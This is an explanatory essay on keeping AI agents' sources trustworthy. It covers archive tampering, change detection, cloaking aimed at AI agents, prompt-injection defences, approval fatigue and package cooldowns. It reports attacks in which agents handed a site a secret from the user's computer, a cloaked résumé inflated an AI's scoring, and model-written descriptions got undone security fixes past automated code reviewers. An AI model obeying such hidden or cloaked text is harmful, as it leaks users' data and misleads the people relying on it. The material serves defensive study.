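An auditor who has no saved copy depends on what the archives happened to collect. *Understanding Web Archiving Services and Their (Mis)Use on Social Media* (2018) summarises an older study that looked up samples of web addresses in 12 archives and found at least one copy for 35% to 90% of them, depending on the sample. Coverage seems to be lower for pages that have vanished. The Internet Archive reports that the Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's study.

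An archive may also have copies of a page but none from the day it was checked. The news site Nieman Lab counted Wayback Machine snapshots of 100 major news sites' home pages in 2025. The total fell from 1.2 million between January 1 and May 15 to 148,628 between May 17 and October 1, according to an excerpt on The Living Library. That is about 89 snapshots per site per day in the first period and 11 in the second. Some sites had much larger drops. The Kyiv Post went from 85 snapshots a day to one, and had none on 52 days, according to Briefly's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*. According to the headline, the cause was a "breakdown" in archiving projects, so publishers probably did not cause this drop.

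However, publishers have begun blocking web archives because they fear that AI companies will collect their articles there. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* reports that 241 news sites in nine countries disallow at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* notes that USA Today Co. owns 87% of those sites, so the total largely reflects one company's decision, and only about 30 sites have other owners. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) draws on a May 2026 Nieman Lab count of more than 340 local news sites in the United States that limit the archive's access. The two counts cover different groups of sites, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

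The 241 sites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but a crawler can ignore it. Kirchner and colleagues found that all eight archives they tested either never requested the file or disregarded it, at least when saving pages on request. So an agent may still be able to save a page from one of these sites. The New York Times has also used technical barriers since late 2025. The Guardian lets the crawler in but, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface.

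The New York Times objects that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies access to its work without permission. Blocking the archive may be a poor remedy. According to the Internet Archive, none of the publishers Nieman Lab interviewed could show direct evidence that anyone had scraped their articles from the Wayback Machine. The EFF, a digital rights group, adds that archived copies are often the only reliable record of how a story first appeared. An agent that quotes news may soon have only a private copy to rely on.

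### Snapshots that outsiders can alter

*Rewriting History* (Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, 2017) describes an attack that changed how a 2011 snapshot of reuters.com looked to everyone who opened it in the Wayback Machine. The original page had loaded material from projecthaile.com, and the snapshot still tried to fetch it from the live web, although nobody owned that domain any more. The researchers bought the domain and used it to add implausible headlines and pictures to the snapshot, without breaking into the archive. They then switched the attack off.

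Only someone who controls a domain that a page once used can do this. The Wayback Machine soon told browsers not to load material from outside the archive. It also began showing when each part of a page was captured, which helps an expert notice a 2017 picture in a 2011 article.

Kirchner and colleagues studied publishers who build the attack into their own pages. In one version, a page contains a script that requests another file from the archive under a date far in the future, such as 2050. The archive returns the copy closest to that date, but at first it has none, so the snapshot looks normal. Years later, the publisher has the archive save that file, and the old snapshot loads it and displays new text. The stored page never changes, so its digest still matches.

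With this and similar methods, the researchers kept control of their own snapshots in seven of the eight archives, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc. All eight were vulnerable to a simpler method, in which a publisher makes the archived page differ from the live one from the start. A page can include a rule that blocks one of its own scripts. The archives drop the rule when they copy the page, so the script runs only in the snapshot, where it can rewrite the text.

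A server can also recognise an archive's crawler by its network address and send it a different page. Three of the archives used only one address each. The researchers found the Wayback Machine's 19 addresses after saving 21 pages.

The researchers experimented only on their own pages, so the results show what a publisher could do but not how many have done it. Perma.cc has since released several fixes, and the Internet Archive was discussing defences with the researchers. An auditor can avoid the delayed attacks by reading the stored files with scripts turned off, though she will then see little of a page that uses a script to load its text. Reading the stored files doesn't help if the server sent the crawler different content from what it sent other visitors.

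### An archive that altered its own pages

Archive.today was the only one of the eight archives that resisted the delayed attacks, because it removes all scripts from the pages it saves. But in February 2026, Wikipedia's editors found that Archive.today's own operator had been changing snapshots.

The discovery came out of a feud between Archive.today and a blogger who had investigated who ran the site. In January, Archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to flood his blog with requests. Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that editors were already debating a ban when evidence of tampering emerged on February 18. In some snapshots, the operator had replaced an alias he used with the blogger's name. Nelson calls this the first known case of a major web archive deliberately and maliciously altering its contents.

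The evidence is good because other archives hold it. An editor had used Megalodon, a Japanese archive, to save Archive.today's version of a blog post while it showed the blogger's name. Archive.today later changed the name back, so without the outside copy the only evidence would have been the editors' word. Nelson argues that archives need a better way to save each other's pages, which would also let an honest archive prove that it had changed nothing. Currently, a lot of detail is lost when one archive copies another's page, and the Megalodon page appeared so small in his browser that he had to search its code for the name.

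On February 20 the editors decided to stop using Archive.today and remove its links. There were more than 695,000 of them on about 400,000 pages, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links*. The French Wikipedia followed, but an administrator declined to ban the site across all Wikimedia projects without a wider discussion.

Some editors objected that many pages survive only on Archive.today, and one asked how a single incident could discredit the whole collection. The known changes were petty, and nobody has shown that the operator altered facts in news stories. Still, the operator is anonymous and so has no reputation to lose. The editors noticed a swapped name while they were already investigating the site, and they might never have noticed a changed figure in another snapshot.

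### Where to keep the copies

| Copy | What it shows | Who has reason to accept it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy and digest | The quotation matches what the operator stored | People who trust the operator | Storage, and care with personal data |
| The same, with an outside timestamp | The file also existed by a certain date | Anyone can check the date, but the text still depends on the operator | A little extra work |
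| One public archive | What the server sent to the archive's crawler | People who trust the archive | Sometimes a fee; the address may become public |
| Several independent archives | Several crawlers received the same passage | Anyone who doubts that all the archives would cheat together | More requests, and some will fail |

Archives are independent for this purpose only if different organisations run them and each fetched the page itself. If one archive copies another's snapshot, as in the Megalodon case, the copy is evidence of what the other archive displayed, but not further evidence of what the original page said. Even independent archives can all record false text if the publisher sends it to each of their crawlers.

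*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019), also from Nelson's group, proposes software that publishes the digests of an archived page and asks several archives to save them, because an intruder who alters a page in one archive could probably alter a digest stored there too. Grouping many pages' digests into one file made checking about 4.5 times faster than keeping a separate file for each page.

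Saved pages take up little storage. In 2021, Archive.today's 500 million pages took up about 700 terabytes, or about 1.4 megabytes each. At that size, an agent that saved 1,000 pages a day would fill about half a terabyte in a year, and less if it kept only the text.

Legal costs are harder to estimate because copyright law differs between countries. A private copy that only an auditor sees seems less likely to provoke a publisher than a public one. A public copy may be more persuasive in court, and *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* cites a 2018 news report that US appeals judges had accepted Wayback Machine evidence. But the Internet Archive lets site owners have their pages removed, so the shop in the example could ask it to take down the snapshot that proves the customer right.

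Archives also close. Rhizome's *Announcement to Conifer Users* (2025) set June 2026 as the end of its archiving service Conifer, though it promised to keep existing collections online. WebCite, an archive that scholars used for their citations, was offline from October 2021 to June 2023 and no longer accepts new pages.

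## How can an agent tell a harmful change from a harmless one?

An agent's software can compare a page with a stored copy to see exactly what has changed, but neither the copy nor a digest shows whether the change matters. Many sources also change too often for every mismatch to count as a warning. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a study that crawled tens of thousands of domains every day, in which only 3% of the script addresses found had content that stayed the same.

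### How many alarms are too many?

Suppose an operator watches 10,000 pages. In one week 500 of them change, and one of those changes is malicious. If the software raises an alarm at every change, somebody has to read 500 alarms to find the malicious one.

A detector that flags 95% of malicious changes and 2% of harmless ones would flag about ten of the 499 harmless changes, or about ten false alarms for each true one. A person can still read that many flagged changes in a morning.

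More generally, let p be the share of changes that are malicious, s the share of malicious changes that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless changes that it flags. The share of alarms that are true is then

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Here p is 1/500. The first row below is the policy of flagging everything, and the others assume that s is 95%.

| Harmless changes flagged (f) | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are true |
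|---|---|---|
| 100% | 499 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 25 | 3.7% |
| 2% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.4% | 2 | 32% |

Because malicious changes are so rare, the operator's workload depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, f. If a malicious change came once a year instead of once a week, the detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise more than 500 false alarms for each true one. The 95% detection rate is also less reliable than it looks, because researchers measure such rates on past attacks, while an attacker with access to the same detector can keep rewording an edit until it passes.

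### Ignoring the parts that change harmlessly

Software can filter out some harmless changes before it computes a digest. The 2019 survey *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* separates changes to a page's content from changes to its layout, appearance and scripts. A program could extract only the visible text, put it in a standard form and then compute the digest, so that a new menu colour wouldn't cause a mismatch.

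Discarding some details before comparing versions works well on structured data. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the replies of MCP tools after dropping fields such as timestamps and request numbers and sorting the rest, and the method worked on every reply they recorded. On a web page, the discarded parts may be the ones that matter. A link can keep the visible word "Download" while its address changes to another server, and a digest of the visible text would still match.

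An agent that relies on one passage can instead compare only that passage. In the documentation example, this would catch the new server in the install command and ignore the footer. But changes to the surrounding text can alter what the passage means, for instance if someone deletes a warning that the command erases existing data. And if the model reads the whole page, it will read any harmful sentence added elsewhere, so the software should give it only the compared passage.

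Perceptual hashes ignore harmless changes in pictures, but an attacker may be able to adjust a different picture until its hash matches. Image datasets face the same weakness. However, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, found that three widely used hashes resisted attack better than earlier studies had suggested. They tested whether an attacker could disguise a known picture so that it no longer matched, or reconstruct a picture from its hash. They did not test whether an attacker could make a new picture match an old hash, which is what swapping a picture unnoticed requires.

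*Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports that the rate of accidental matches between unrelated pictures was at or near zero for most of the hashes it tested, but 100% for one of them in the configuration used. A low accidental rate is necessary, but it doesn't show that a deliberate match is hard to make.

### Similarity scores

Many agent systems compare texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects tend to get similar lists. The software calculates the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and accepts the new text if the score is above a threshold.

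Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a system of this kind that was already in use to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. The system accepted all 56 harmful rewrites, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". That pair scored 0.96 for similarity, above the threshold of 0.60. The system also accepted all 15 harmless rewrites, so its results did not distinguish them from the harmful ones.

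A stricter threshold would not have made the similarity check reliable. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless rewrites stayed below 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The check fails because reversing an instruction often takes only one word, while a harmless rewording may replace nearly all of them. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grant funding. Adding the words "very well" lowered the similarity to the original to 0.96, but negating the sentence left it at 0.98.

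Better embedding models can partly distinguish reversals of meaning from paraphrases. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best models ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time. But no single threshold worked across different kinds of wording, and a repair that scored 75% on one set of texts fell to 53% on texts from a separate writing session. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Similarity scores are still a poor safeguard for text an agent will act on, because they can fail to flag a change from "withhold" to "administer".

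An attacker can also stay under a threshold by making changes gradually. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes a tool that becomes harmful through a series of changes, each too small to cause alarm. An agent can measure the total change by comparing each version with the one the operator originally approved, instead of with last week's.

### A language model that reads the differences

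Unlike the methods above, a language model can judge what a change would do. The best results come from work on software packages. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025) used a program to compare each new version with the previous one and remove everything that wasn't new. This cut the code to read by an average of 95%. A model then checked the remaining code for malicious behaviour.

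The models flagged all 209 malicious samples, and the best of them flagged only 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates, or 0.4%. The best earlier method had a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At the npm registry's rate of roughly 15 updates a minute, false alarms would fall from more than 1,000 a day to about 86. Each update takes an average of 36 seconds to check, so nine copies of the system running in parallel could keep up.

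The perfect score came from a set of 209 samples, of which only 46 were real malicious updates. The other 163 were harmful copies of well-known packages, and these copies all used the same general technique with no attempt to hide it. Wyss and colleagues also found that mildly disguising the code to confuse language models got malicious updates past them.

A harmful change that looks like an ordinary bug is much harder to recognise. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 247 files with known security flaws and 250 repaired files. With neutral instructions, five of the six flagged over 95% of the flawed files, but also at least 88% of the repaired ones. Some of the flags on repaired files may have pointed to other real defects, but the models still barely distinguished the two groups, which usually differed by only a few lines.

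The models also detected flaws less often when the instructions said the code was free of them. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97% to 4%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 96% to 89%. The researchers then tested two automated code reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, with changes that undid earlier security repairs. They had a model write a reassuring description of each change and revise it against a private copy of the reviewer until the change passed. This succeeded for 32 of 33 flaws. Crude reassurances did not work and sometimes raised suspicion.

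Hiding the description from the reviewer restored detection in every affected case. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises other research that similarly found that separating code from its comments protected a model better than telling it to distrust the comments. It also describes a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, so newer models may resist the simpler tricks.

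An operator can therefore give the reviewing model the changed code without the publisher's release notes. That separation is impossible for a documentation page or a skill, because the prose that might persuade the model is also what it has to review. The reviewing model should at least have no tools and no access to secrets, so that a hostile text can do no more than cause a wrong verdict.

### Signals outside the text

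An agent can also judge a change by who controls the source, where it leads and what it asks for. For scripts that change too often to pin, So and colleagues propose rules of this kind. A website's owner writes rules that should stay true, such as which network serves the script, and the visitor's browser blocks the request if one is broken.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) gives some idea of how many alarms such a rule would raise for MCP. The study compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public registry over about eleven months. Just over half had changed their description, packages or address, and at least half of those did so on the day they were first published. There were 16,627 changes in total, about 350 a week, but only 441 of them, about nine a week, moved a server's address to a different host while its name stayed the same.

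Nine cases a week is few enough to investigate. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a company that changed its hosting from one that lost control of its name. Popularity doesn't help much either, since a server's GitHub stars barely correlated with the number of weaknesses a scanner found in its code.

Each signal has innocent causes and misses some attacks.

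| Signal | A common innocent cause | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The domain has a new owner | A company sells a product | Authors who turn malicious, as with postmark-mcp |
| A project has a new maintainer | A volunteer retires | A patient newcomer such as Jia Tan, whose harmful release came long after he joined |
| The address redirects to another host | The publisher reorganises its site | Edits at the old address |
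| An add-on requests new permissions | It has a new feature | Misuse of permissions it already holds |
| A command appears where there were only facts | The publisher adds installation steps | A false fact, such as a wrong price |

Domain records are worth watching, but simple rules can mistake harmless changes for harmful ones. *Domijn* (2026), a study of Dutch domain registrars, advises owners to monitor their registration data and the records that point a domain at its servers, because a change can indicate tampering. *DomainHarvester* (2024) labels a domain untrustworthy if its name servers, the machines that hold those records, differ between two crawls. That rule would also label a firm's domain untrustworthy if the firm had switched to a better provider.

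The last row of the table may be the most useful for agents. *MCPShield* (2026) treats change alone as harmless. Its warning signs include instructions in a tool's output, requests for access keys and contact with new domains. Software can check for much of this without understanding the text, by listing every command, web address, email recipient and permission in the approved version and flagging any that are new in a later version. This would have caught the documentation page's new server, the Paperclip setup instructions and the author's email address in postmark-mcp's code. An attacker can hide an address by assembling it from pieces, but that looks odd in a documentation page.

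A harmful change can also make a page look different from the rest of its website. *DeltaPhish* (Corona, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) used such differences to find phishing pages, which imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. It detected more than 99% of them and misclassified under 1% of legitimate pages. However, one altered line in a real page would not stand out the way a fake bank login on a florist's website does.

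An operator can't see a remote tool's code but can test what the tool does. Chen and colleagues save a tool's replies to a set of test inputs at approval, then later resend a random selection of those inputs and compare the new replies with the saved ones. Over eleven weeks, 7 of 59 real tools changed their replies even though their version numbers stayed the same. In an experiment with ten altered tools, two always passed because none of the stored inputs triggered the altered behaviour. The method also can't detect a tool that replies correctly while sending a copy of the data elsewhere, as postmark-mcp did.

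### When the server answers the checker differently

These comparisons work only if the checker sees what the agent sees. A server can cloak a page by showing AI visitors a different version. If the operator checks the address again in an ordinary browser, the page may match Monday's digest while the agent reads something else. The repeated check then makes the operator more confident in a source that has changed.

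Recognising an agent can be easy for a website. The software driving an agent's browser often leaves traces that a server can detect, and some companies publish details that identify their agents (Zychlinski, 2025, *A Whole New World*). *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) collected and analysed such traces from AI tools that visited websites set up for the purpose.

*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the security company SPLX, demonstrates cloaking, in which a site shows AI visitors different content from what people see. SPLX had Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, score five invented job applicants from their web pages. One applicant's server sent AI visitors an inflated résumé, and she came first with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave the same model the résumé that people saw, she came last with 26. Zychlinski built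 a test site that asked only AI visitors for a secret stored on the user's computer, and agents running three leading models of the time all complied. Both are small demonstrations on purpose-built sites, and they don't show how common cloaking against agents is.

The agent's software can avoid part of the problem by checking the same download that the model will read. This catches a server that starts cloaking after approval, if the approved copy was clean. If the server has cloaked from the beginning, the operator needs a second copy, fetched with an ordinary browser from another network.

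A difference between the two copies is only weak evidence of a harmful change. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), a study of blocking and tracking on 2,000 popular websites, reports that only about half of what its two AI agents observed also appeared in visits by human participants. Sites vary their pages by country, login and cookie consent, so the agent should focus on comparing the passage or command it will use.

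### Agreement between sources

An agent can also check whether other sources support the changed text. Suppose each of four websites has a 5% chance of carrying a particular false claim. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all four carry it is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If three of them copied the claim from the fourth, the chance is still 5%, so their agreement is no better evidence than the fourth site alone.

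Sources often copy one another, as the false inventor of the toaster showed, and an attacker can also fake agreement. Google DeepMind researchers warn, according to SecurityWeek, that somebody with many false identities could subvert systems that rely on consensus. Ten new websites with the same unusual sentence are therefore weaker evidence than two sources that an attacker would have to break into separately. For an install command, those two sources might be the project's documentation and its entry in the package registry.

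An agent can't always confirm a change with a second source. A shop is the only source for its new returns policy, and a genuine security warning may appear in one place hours before anyone repeats it. An agent that waited for other sources to agree would be slow to accept the updates that matter most.

### Asking the user to approve again

When the software can't decide, it can ask a person, but people who see many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The company later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

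In a controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with its automated check, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

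If the operator in the invented example responded to alarms as these testers did, the detector would catch 95% of malicious changes, but the operator would stop only about 13% (0.95 × 0.136).

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though perhaps often because they wanted something different rather than because they had spotted a danger. Users see plans less often than commands, and a plan explains what will happen. A request about a changed source could also explain the change by showing the old and new lines side by side, with the reason it was flagged. Anthropic did not test requests of that kind, so it is unknown how many harmful changes they would help people catch.

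## When should an agent keep an old copy, and when should it check again?

If people approve most of the warnings they see, the operator has to decide in advance what an agent should do about sources that may change. The agent can keep using the copy that somebody approved, or fetch the source again and use the current version. Each policy has defenders, and other people think the choice should depend on what the agent is about to do.

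### Keeping every source fixed

Srivastava (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts That Wiki. Should It?*, describes building an agent to repair computer systems at night. The agent followed a runbook, a page of repair steps on an internal wiki, and could delete and rebuild whole groups of servers. The security team asked what would happen if someone edited the page. Srivastava concludes that approving a source doesn't mean approving every later version of it. He wants operators to treat instructions like code, so that the agent reads an approved snapshot and a person reviews each edit before it goes into a new one.

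Srivastava tried this on 100 scenarios, 40 of which used altered instructions. Checking the source's integrity stopped 37 of the 40, while a filter for malicious content stopped 14. The integrity check also blocked 4 of the 60 legitimate runs. This is weak evidence, because he gives few details of the scenarios. The three edits that the integrity check missed changed only thresholds and conditions. A digest comparison would have caught them, so the check he tested was apparently looser than the one he recommends.

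In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025) argue more broadly for authenticated sources, signed data and several independent channels. They also warn that "encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors", and pinning a bad page has the same effect.

The best objection to fixed copies is that they miss corrections. According to *Original Sin of npm* (2026), developers fix a vulnerable npm package an average of about four years and eleven months after uploading the first vulnerable version. An operator can therefore review a package competently, pin it, and still be running it long after attackers have learned to exploit it, with the digest matching on every check.

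Promising to review each update can also lead to never updating. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that projects using Maven, a package system for Java, mostly adopted security fixes during routine updates, not in response to news of a flaw. Most of the delay came before anyone opened a request to update. Old copies of harmful code persist too. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found malicious Go packages still available from Go's package service after their source projects had disappeared from GitHub.

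### Fetching afresh and treating everything as untrusted

Under the opposite policy, the agent reads the current page and assumes that anybody may have written it. Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, accept that agents must read untrusted sources to be useful but doubt that current models can do so safely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem. Most proposals therefore enforce the separation with ordinary software outside the model.

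Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the governing rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs, including these:

- The agent fixes its plan before it reads anything. Asked to send today's schedule to John Doe, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one address, and the software allows no other calls. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can change what the email says.
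- One model plans and uses tools but never sees the untrusted text. Another model reads the text and has no tools. If it finds an email address, it stores the address in a variable, and ordinary software fills in the value when the tool runs.

Another design, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds counts as untrusted, and the software can refuse an important action if untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) combines a fixed plan with a monitor that allows or denies every tool call, including read-only calls.

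Newly fetched text can still do harm even if it contains no commands. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgement manipulation. The agent has to read data to make a decision, so false data can lead it to the wrong one. For example, if a page shows an altered bank account number, the agent can send a payment to the wrong account while following its plan exactly.

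Strict separation also prevents some useful work. For example, an agent that may never run a command it has read cannot install software by following the documentation. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that earlier agents of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo than unprotected agents. They consider the comparison unfair because, in practice, the unprotected agents would repeatedly stop to ask a person for approval. They give their own agent the security rules in advance so that it can plan around them. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks than an earlier agent with the same protection.

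The benefit is hard to measure. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran 105 AgentDojo attacks, and every model tested resisted all of them even with the enforcement switched off, so the test can't show whether enforcement helps. It also doesn't show that the models are safe without enforcement, because zero failures in 105 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%, and a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

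A more serious limit is that these designs protect against hostile data but not hostile tools. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the tools' programs are trustworthy, so their agent would not have stopped postmark-mcp. Skills don't fit the scheme either, because their purpose is to give instructions. There is no obvious substitute for pinning tools and skills.

### Varying the treatment with what is at stake

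Part of Srivastava's advice depends on what the agent is doing. He would let it use less certain sources when it is only reading, but require an approved snapshot before it deletes servers or revokes passwords. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing package updates, now follows a similar rule. It waits until an ordinary release is three days old but proposes security fixes at once, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

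This seems the most reasonable policy, because the same page can be harmless when an agent summarizes it and dangerous when an agent follows it as instructions. But whoever assigns the grades can easily make mistakes. Srivastava's sample code names five actions that need an approved source, including reducing the number of servers but not increasing it. An altered wiki page could therefore lead an agent to add servers and run up a large bill. The code is only an illustration, but real lists can have similar gaps. It is safer to list the actions that don't need an approved source and require one for everything else.

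Few people want to maintain detailed grades. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 251 Dependabot configurations with a waiting period in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. About 97% set one general delay, and fewer than 10% used any of the separate settings for major, minor and patch releases. A policy with two or three grades and sensible defaults is therefore more likely to last than one with ten.

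Attackers can also try to manipulate the grading. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) suggests that someone who has slipped harmful code into a new version could report a security flaw in the previous one, so that users install the new version without waiting. Stricter rules, however, can block legitimate updates. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found that pnpm, a package installer, blocked a genuine security fix for the package uuid because pnpm's trust rule mixed the histories of different release lines.

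### Waiting before accepting an update

A waiting period, or cooldown, gives others time to find a harmful release. In November 2025 the developer William Woodruff looked at ten prominent attacks on software packages. In eight, the harmful release was available for less than a week, and a 14-day wait would have avoided nine of the ten. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

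Later cases fit the pattern. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five attacks that lasted between 30 minutes and a day. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, describes two more attacks there. Harmful versions of one package, LiteLLM, were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the roughly two and a half hours they were available. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, so they fetched the newest version automatically.

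Slower attacks exist too. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a PyPI package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud for more than three years.

| Attack | Time before removal or discovery | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May 2026 | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Bitwarden's command-line program, April 2026 | 93 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| telnyx, 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
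| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Yes |
| Paperclip skills, July 2026 | About 3 weeks | No |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About 5 weeks | No |
| PyPI password stealer, 2021 | More than 3 years | No |

The fast cases are probably unrepresentative because they involved popular packages, which thousands of people install within hours and researchers watch closely. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), which covered malicious packages more generally, found that they were available for a median of 67 days and a mean of 209 before anyone publicly reported them. Registries have become faster since then. PyPI (2025) dealt with 92% of malware reports within 24 hours, measured from the report rather than from the upload.

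An attacker who plans far enough ahead can outlast any practical waiting period. Daily Security Review's *Malicious NuGet Packages Found With Time-Delay Payloads Targeting Databases and ICS Devices* describes harmful code set to activate in 2027 and 2028.

The wait also has to restart with every new version. *ConfuGuard* (2025) studied 240 malicious npm packages with names resembling those of other packages. In 32 of them, the harmful code appeared at least five days after the first release, so an operator who checked only the package's age would have allowed it.

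### What happens if everyone waits

Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait rely on others to be attacked first. If everybody waited, there might be no early victims to raise the alarm.

If everyone waits seven days before installing a new version, whether the wait prevents an attack depends on how the attack is found. If scanners can recognise the harmful code on the first day, nobody installs it. If it can be detected only through its effects on victims, the attack spreads as before, a week later. Woodruff replies that security companies are paid to search new packages and don't need victims to find attacks, and that some people will always update immediately.

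The PyPI incidents offer some support to both sides. Thirteen reports from worried users helped PyPI respond to the LiteLLM attack. In the telnyx case, reports from a group of trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine. But Freund discovered the XZ backdoor because he was running the harmful version. *on dependency cooldowns* adds that past attackers expected their targets to update quickly, so nobody knows how attackers would behave if most targets waited.

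Paterson proposes that the registry itself hold each release for a few days before distributing it. Scanners could examine the release during that time, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would recognise a release they hadn't made. Debian, a Linux distribution, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A hold at the registry would protect people who never set up a waiting period, though urgent fixes would need a way to bypass it. Woodruff agrees that this approach would be better but thinks registries would find it hard to take away instant publication.

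Until registries do this, three to seven days is a reasonable wait for ordinary packages. The wait should be set for the whole computer, as PyPI recommends. A project's setting may not apply when an agent runs its own install command outside the project.

Waiting before accepting a change probably offers less protection for skills and web pages, because fewer people are searching them for attacks, as the Paperclip case suggests. For these sources, the operator has to review the change during the delay.

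### How often to check again

For sources that the agent uses continually, the operator can estimate a checking interval. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the number of harmful changes per day, and h the harm per day until somebody notices. If the agent checks every T days, the checks cost c/T a day. A harmful change that arrives at a random moment lasts T/2 days on average before the next check, so it does hT/2 of harm. The total daily cost is

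c/T + λhT/2.

Frequent checks make the first term large, and rare checks make the second term large. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(λh)).

Suppose a check costs $0.01, a harmful change does $5 of damage a day, and such changes happen at a rate of 0.001 a day, or about one every three years. Then T = √(0.02/0.005) = 2 days, and the total cost is one cent a day. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, because checking every day or every four days would cost 1.25 cents a day.

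The rate λ is the hardest number to find. For pages that support a cited fact, Zhang measured a 5.8% loss of support over about three years, which gives a λ of roughly 0.00005 a day. With the same costs, the agent should check such a page about every nine days.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Every check detects a harmful change if there is one. A check that misses a reworded instruction today will probably miss it again tomorrow.
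- The cost c covers false alarms as well as computing. If reviewing them raises the average cost to four cents, the best interval doubles to four days.
- Harm builds up steadily and stops once somebody notices.
- The timing is random. An attacker who knows the schedule can make the change just after a check and undo it just before the next.

The formula fails when a single use can do irreversible harm. Suppose an agent runs a setup script from a web page ten times a day, and one run of a harmful version would destroy $50,000 worth of data. With the same λ, the expected loss is about $50 a day. Checking every day instead of every two days would hardly reduce it, because the agent would nearly always run the harmful version before the next check. Checking before every run costs ten cents a day and could prevent nearly all the loss, if the agent runs the exact bytes it checked.

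### A working procedure

An agent can combine these rules into a procedure with three grades of source: those that inform it, those that supply a current value such as a price, and those that give it instructions.

1. At approval, the agent's software saves a copy, its digest, the address, the date, and the passage or command that matters. It also records who approved the source, which grade it has, what else it loads, and when the approval ends.
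2. Before each use, the software compares the exact content that the model will read with the approved version. For a current value, it fetches a new one and checks it against the user's limits. For a pinned source, it also looks for security notices, retractions and corrections, which a matching digest cannot reveal.
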